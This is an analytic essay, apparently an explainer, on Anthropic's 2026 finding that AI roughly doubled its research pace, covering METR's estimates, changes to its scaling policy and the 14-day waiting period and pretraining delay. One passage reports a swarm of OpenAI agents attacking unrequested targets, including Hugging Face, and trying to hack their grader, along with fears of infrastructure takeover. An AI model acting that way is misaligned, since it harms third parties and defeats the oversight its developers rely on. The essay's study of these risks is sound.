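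A simplified model, which is not Kwa's own, shows why the answer is well below eight. Suppose that research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and that everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then produces 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research. If the exponent on code is one third instead of one half, research output only doubles.

Kwa presented the result as a personal opinion, said that others at METR disagreed with it, and noted that Claude had checked the math but no second person had. The assumption about quality is the weak point, because when code becomes easier to write, people also write code they would previously have skipped, such as extra tests and small tools, and the average line is then worth less.

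Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids counting lines of code, but their answers vary with the question. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense because AI saves the most time on tasks that suit it, and people do more of those tasks once they are easy, including some that were not worth doing by hand. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even the smaller figures.

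In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined what a fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if its employees could instead do four hours of work, including meetings, in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. This is a good test for any productivity claim because faster coding alone would not pass it.

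Even a true fourfold gain would probably not double the pace of progress. If labor and computing power matter equally in research, four times as much labor makes algorithms improve twice as fast. But progress also comes from larger training runs, and their growth would not speed up. Cotra therefore estimates that doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve roughly two to three times as fast, which takes about four to nine times as much labor.

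The table shows what this reasoning implies for several of the reported gains. The calculations assume that larger training runs and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and that only labor changes. The overall pace is then (1 + √*g*)/2, where *g* is the gain in labor.

| Gain in research labor | Where the figure comes from | Resulting pace of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | Upper end of the value reported in METR's survey | 1.2 times |
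| 4 times | Median estimate in Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | Upper end of Cotra's range | 2 times |
| 12 times | Informal reports from Anthropic staff, cited by Cotra | 2.2 times |

The real requirement is probably higher, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Allowing for this, Cotra estimated a gain of perhaps ten times, which she said fits surprisingly well with the twelve times that staff were reporting. The match is encouraging but weak, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true gain was closer to four times, either the model is wrong or the pace had not doubled.

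### What outsiders can measure for themselves

People outside the company can test its public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published such tests for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. One of METR's measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

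This measure can improve rapidly without accelerating. If the time horizon rose from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months by doubling every four months, progress would be fast but steady. The pace would double only if each doubling took two months. The study also covers public models, not Anthropic's internal ones, so it can't confirm or refute METR's estimate for Anthropic.

Well-informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Cotra thought the findings pointed to faster progress than most outside researchers had forecast, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research.

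### How an acceleration can go unnoticed

A company that measures its average pace of progress over the past year will be slow to notice a change. If Anthropic's pace doubled overnight and stayed there, the average after six months would be only 1.5 times the old pace, because half of the year measured would predate the change. The average would take a full year to double.

| Months since the pace doubled | Twelve-month average | The same, if results take three months to appear |
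| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The last column allows for the delay between doing research and finishing a model that benefits from it. Three months is only an illustration, but some delay is unavoidable. In this example, Anthropic would have been working at double speed for half a year while its benchmark trend showed an increase of only 25%, which is small enough to attribute to one good model.

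Anthropic could average over a shorter period, such as three months. That average would catch up much sooner, but it might contain only one or two new models, so one unusually good or bad result could swing it. The problem is worse on a saturated benchmark, where a model that has improved a great deal may gain only a point or two.

The same arithmetic applies to METR's 1.9, which is an average over the whole period since October 2025. If the pace jumped to 1.9 at the start and then held steady, it was still 1.9 a year later. If it climbed steadily from 1, it must have reached 2.8 by the end. METR's figures do not show which happened. A steady climb would be much more worrying, and it would also make Anthropic's expectation of a doubling easy to understand.

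Anthropic can have plenty of early signs of the acceleration and still recognize it late. Staff can see how they work from day to day, but a team that gets twice as much done may not be able to tell whether the company's models are improving twice as fast, for the same reasons that code is a poor measure.

### Which acceleration did Anthropic miss?

Anthropic admitted in the November amendments that it had failed to identify a past acceleration in time, but it did not say which one. It most likely meant the speed-up of 2025, when METR's faster trend began in October. Anthropic published its February report four months later, when a twelve-month average would have shown only about 1.3 times the old pace, even if the true pace was already 1.9 times. At that point Anthropic was relying on its staff survey and mainly asking whether AI could fully automate research. By August it was discussing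 the speed-up as something that had already happened.

If the admission refers to that episode, it is a little less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic does not think AI caused the 2025 speed-up. The company would have missed a change in its own pace, but not the start of a feedback loop. It could probably miss the start of a feedback loop too, though, since both would show up in the same measurements.

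The acceleration of early 2026 fits less well. Anthropic privately estimated in August that the speedup was close to a factor of two, so the company had noticed it and was unsure only about its size.

Anthropic may also have learned something new in the autumn. Its estimates were rising quickly, and Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only about six weeks before his article of 9 November. METR finished its work at the company on 29 October, after the original filing, which lacked the admission, and before the first amendment, which contained it. Perhaps Anthropic and METR found in their analysis that month that research had sped up earlier than Anthropic had realized. Only the dates support this explanation in the public record, whereas Anthropic had itself described the speed-up of 2025.

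## What follows once the threshold is met?

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must address the matter in its next risk report, and it has a list of safety projects it was already planning. Until February 2026 it had made a stronger promise, which was not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic delayed its next large model in November 2026, but it gave reasons other than the threshold.

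### Anthropic's own plans

For each threshold in the policy, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, it plans to:

- fund and complete "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behavior by staff or AI systems, and training that departs from the public constitution describing how Claude should behave
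- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings, and test whether its auditing methods would catch a problem
- make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's restrictions, than all the established participants in its bug bounty program combined
- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside party.

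Anthropic notes that the list only summarizes commitments from the rest of the policy and related documents, so meeting the threshold does not start this work. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by 2 April, seven months before the determination. It tracks such projects in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that the policy describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

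The risk reports are more binding. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. In it, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the accompanying recommendations. It must also explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway, its board and the trust that can elect most of the board must both approve the report.

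Anthropic might have to publish earlier because of a new model. If it determines that a model in use inside the company could pose far greater risks from automated research than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The future models that led to the November determination might well meet this condition once staff begin using them.

Outside review is required if the trust requests it, though such a review can be private. Otherwise, it is required only if the risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewing organization may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve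 it.

Such a review would only partly solve the problem METR had in November. The reviewer still could not publish confidential information, but it would have to say whether it agreed with the redactions and whether they hid anything important to its disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic also may not have to arrange a review yet unless the trust requests one, because the company has not said that any existing model crosses the threshold.

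### What Anthropic recommends for everyone

Anthropic's own plans are mostly things to do, while its recommendations for the industry are things to prove.

| Danger | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of a model | Complete ambitious security research | Show that theft would not make even a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
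| Misuse by customers | Beat bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks | Show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
| Misuse by insiders | Log critical work and search the logs | Show that the model would not much help even the staff with the most access to cause a catastrophe |
| Dangerous goals in a model | Assess alignment systematically | Show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, even if AI has tampered with the evidence |

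Anthropic could finish every project in the middle column and still be unable to make the arguments in the right column. For example, a security project can end on schedule without producing a system that would keep out a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic thinks protection against theft would probably require about the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. The recommendation on insiders covers even the chief executive, whom a company's security staff may find hard to restrain.

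Anthropic wrote that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to these recommendations, though it uses them to plan its safety work and lobbying. If it concludes in its next risk report that it falls short of them, it can still continue, as long as it explains why it thinks the benefits are worth the risk.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Before 2026, falling short would have had a clearer consequence. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold came with required safeguards. For the old entry-level research threshold, for example, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. If a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards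 were ready, Anthropic had promised to hold it back.

Anthropic removed the general promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. In the current policy, Anthropic explains the removal as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections" set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had also found lists of required controls too rigid, because nobody could say far in advance which controls a future model would need.

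Another argument for the change is that a company should openly withdraw a promise it expects to break under pressure, so that investors, staff and governments can plan around what it will actually do.

But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company. A promise that depends on what rivals do gives the least protection in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic gave up its promise while conceding in the policy that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses and loses ground to reckless ones, "has not yet arisen".

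The collective action argument is stronger against an indefinite halt than against a short one, because a company may become irrelevant if it stops for years but probably not if it stops for two months to fix a known weakness. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as a delay of up to three months for any model that crosses a threshold, while the company completes the matching safeguards. Its decision in November to delay a model by at least six weeks suggests that it could keep such a promise.

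### When Anthropic would still have to stop

Anthropic kept a conditional version of the promise in an appendix to the policy. It applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic loses its lead.

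Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but does not have to delay.

The determination may have brought Anthropic closer to the first case, because the word "imminently" lets a forecast count here too. But that case also requires clear evidence that nobody else is close behind. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have that evidence. The other case requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safeguards, and companies keep most of that information confidential.

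This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay then, although the company wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

### What the filing and the roadmap promised

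Anthropic mentioned three follow-up steps in the November amendments: evaluating the implications, reporting further and considering whether to require human approval for some research decisions. It set no deadline for them. Version 3.4 was still the current policy on 2 December, three weeks after the determination, so Anthropic had not added a new approval requirement to it.

Such a requirement would add to the policy. Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. Anthropic also plans to log its research and check the logs for problems. But its plans for this threshold don't require a person to approve an experiment or a change to the training process before AI carries it out. An approval step could prevent a bad decision that logs can reveal only afterwards, as long as the person approving it understands the work.

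The nearest deadline is 15 January 2027, when Anthropic planned to have a framework on the pace of development, according to the October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The framework would be a natural place to say what a doubled pace should change, although Anthropic set this goal before the determination and not in response to it. Anthropic also delayed its next large training run until January. If the run begins before the framework is ready, the company will have made its first major decision under a doubled pace without the framework.

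### From one essay to the next

In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic told investors something similar in November, though Amodei was writing about the whole industry and gave no figure.

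The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and use it for its own attacks.

Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, democratic countries and their AI companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would seek wider coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are advanced enough to learn from. He argued that a pause in 2023 would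 have been of little use because models then could not yet deceive or act independently in ways worth studying.

The evaluators also matter for the policy's conditional promises. If they worked inside every leading company, Anthropic could get much better evidence about its competitors' safeguards and would have fewer grounds for saying it did not know whether it had to delay.

The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies endorsed the idea within hours, but that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. By the end of November the Anthropic evaluators had started work. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for US legislation, along with measures Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. The principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on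 AI improving AI, and rules that block a model with dangerous capabilities until its safeguards catch up.

The last principle closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February. Amodei was asking the government to impose on every company a rule that Anthropic no longer imposed on itself. His request is consistent with the collective action argument, since a law would bind competitors too. But the request also means Anthropic considers such a rule workable, which weakens the complaint that fixed requirements are too rigid.

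### What Anthropic did on 30 November

The speed limit is the measure most closely related to the threshold. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum from AI writing routine code to AI building its successors without human understanding. To draw a line between these extremes, he suggests that the law impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. A regulator could extend the wait substantially.

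Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it "will not apply that model to research" on making future AI more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Parekh adds that staff may still use the model for safety and security work then. This gives safety researchers a small head start with each such model.

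Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

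Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, for CNN. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the pause lasts until the company has better classifiers for detecting misuse, and that Anthropic has limited internal use of one advanced model until it has tested it further. The release pause has no fixed end. The six-week delay applies to training, though some headlines reported it as a delay to a release. Customers keep access to all the models Anthropic already sells.

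The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security from the teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Moving staff may have a longer effect than the delay itself, because a researcher who spends a year on security can't do capabilities research during that time.

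Most of these steps strengthen safeguards that the policy associates with the threshold, such as protection against theft, alignment work and better defenses against misuse. The delay and the waiting period go beyond what the policy required, since Anthropic's own plans in it include neither. But Parekh reports that Amodei called the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume training.

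### Did the threshold lead to the delay?

Amodei introduced the measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles" (his principles for legislation), not as a consequence of meeting the threshold. He attributed the delay to the higher standard that Anthropic wanted for its next generation of models, and described the 14-day wait as a first step toward a speed limit. He did not mention the threshold or the November determination in any of these explanations.

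The timing still makes a connection plausible. Anthropic decided on the delay "recently", and pretraining had been due to start in November, the month of the determination. Amodei was also worried about AI speeding up AI research, which is what the threshold is meant to detect. The measures may have resulted from the evaluation Anthropic promised in the filing.

Other causes are plausible. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism of the company from AI safety advocates, who had once been its closest allies. Amodei had also been arguing for slower progress since September, and it would have been awkward to keep doing so without slowing anything at Anthropic. The company might have taken the same steps even if it had still considered itself just below the threshold.

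If meeting the threshold led to the delay, Anthropic's policy influences its decisions more than the text requires, and outsiders can expect a similar reaction if research speeds up again. If the company's leaders decided on the delay independently, meeting the threshold has so far had no visible effect on development. The public explanations support the second reading better, but only weakly, because a company can have reasons it doesn't give.

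### How much time do the measures buy?

A wait delays a company's research by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster than the old one. In a 14-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so it loses 2.8 days. Twelve such waits would delay it by about 34 days. The loss would be larger if each new model were a bigger improvement on the last.

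*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) give more detailed estimates. Lifland wrote the first for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Both use that group's model of how AI progress might accelerate, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

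| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's version covers models that advance the frontier, so its effect depends heavily on how Anthropic decides which models do. If new models already spend two weeks in safety tests before researchers can use them, the rule will change very little. If only Anthropic waits, a competitor could reach these milestones first.

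Gould and Bostock conclude that even the proposed law would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. They find that a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, compared with about 2.6 for a 14-day wait. At the lower rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months, and probably longer, because the delay per day of waiting keeps falling as the wait gets longer.

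Amodei and Lifland disagree more sharply about the pretraining delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime, so the large run can use six more weeks of improvements when it starts in January. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that this would make up for "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

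The two estimates are partly about different things. A six-week pause can cause a real commercial loss if it delays the next model, even if that model ends up more capable than it would have been and the longer trend hardly changes. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on their later training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out, although another commenter thought someone inside the company would expose a fake pause.

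Anthropic said the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model weights, the files that contain a trained model, before the next model exists. The number of days gained is therefore also a poor measure of whether it succeeded. The delay will have been worthwhile if Anthropic fixes a serious weakness by January, even if powerful AI arrives only three days later, but even a longer delay would not have helped if security is much the same by then.

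The delay did not seem to worry investors much. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45, after briefly falling below the $83 offer price the week before. One day's price is weak evidence, but it is some reason to doubt that a longer delay would necessarily lower a company's share price.

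### Should Anthropic stop?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the waiting period is nearly worthless. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where people can no longer stop it. If all progress stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, since research continues with older models. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do.

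He particularly objects that Anthropic could do much more. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted for itself. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay fully automated research by only about two weeks. A longer wait would set a company back further if its rivals did not have to wait, but Anthropic seems to have room for one before it would fall far behind.

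Lifland is more favorable to the measures. He called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thought it useful for Anthropic to practice the technique. But he disagrees with Amodei about what making AI safe requires. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and Lifland took him to mean that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

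He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's experience supports him, because the company repeatedly redefined its AI R&D threshold and still had to rely on forecasts and judgment to decide whether it had met the threshold. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap would also restrict harmless research and would need adjusting as algorithms became more efficient.

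Amodei argues against stopping because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic can improve the industry from within through what he calls a race to the top. For example, when recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies often become interested in it. He argues that this works best for a company in the lead, although he admits that leading also speeds up the field.

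Anthropic had expressed doubts in June about pausing alone, because a lone pause would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to agree, as well as rules on what starts and ends it and who supervises it.

The race to the top is in tension with this argument, because if responsible practices spread by example, a company that stops might also persuade others to slow down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects instead that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to run the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He considers the standard at the "top" woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a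 footnote.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gave illustrative odds in support of Anthropic's position. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The calculation leaves out the chance that others would stop too. If a coordinated halt would raise the odds to 95%, and Anthropic's example has a chance *q* of bringing one about, then stopping gives a 0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) chance of a good outcome. That is better than 80% only if *q* is above about 57%. If Anthropic's involvement raises the odds only from 60% to 65%, *q* needs to be just above 14%.

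Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much safer AI is in Anthropic's hands and how likely competitors are to stop if Anthropic does. Amodei's answer to the first question is the least well supported part of his case. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good work and moderate caution can make the risks small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but their success there is limited evidence about models that can do most of the research on their successors.

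Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is now the closest thing the company has to its old promise to stop if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards. Outsiders could point to such a crossing as a reason to stop, but the new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Amodei attached no test to it.
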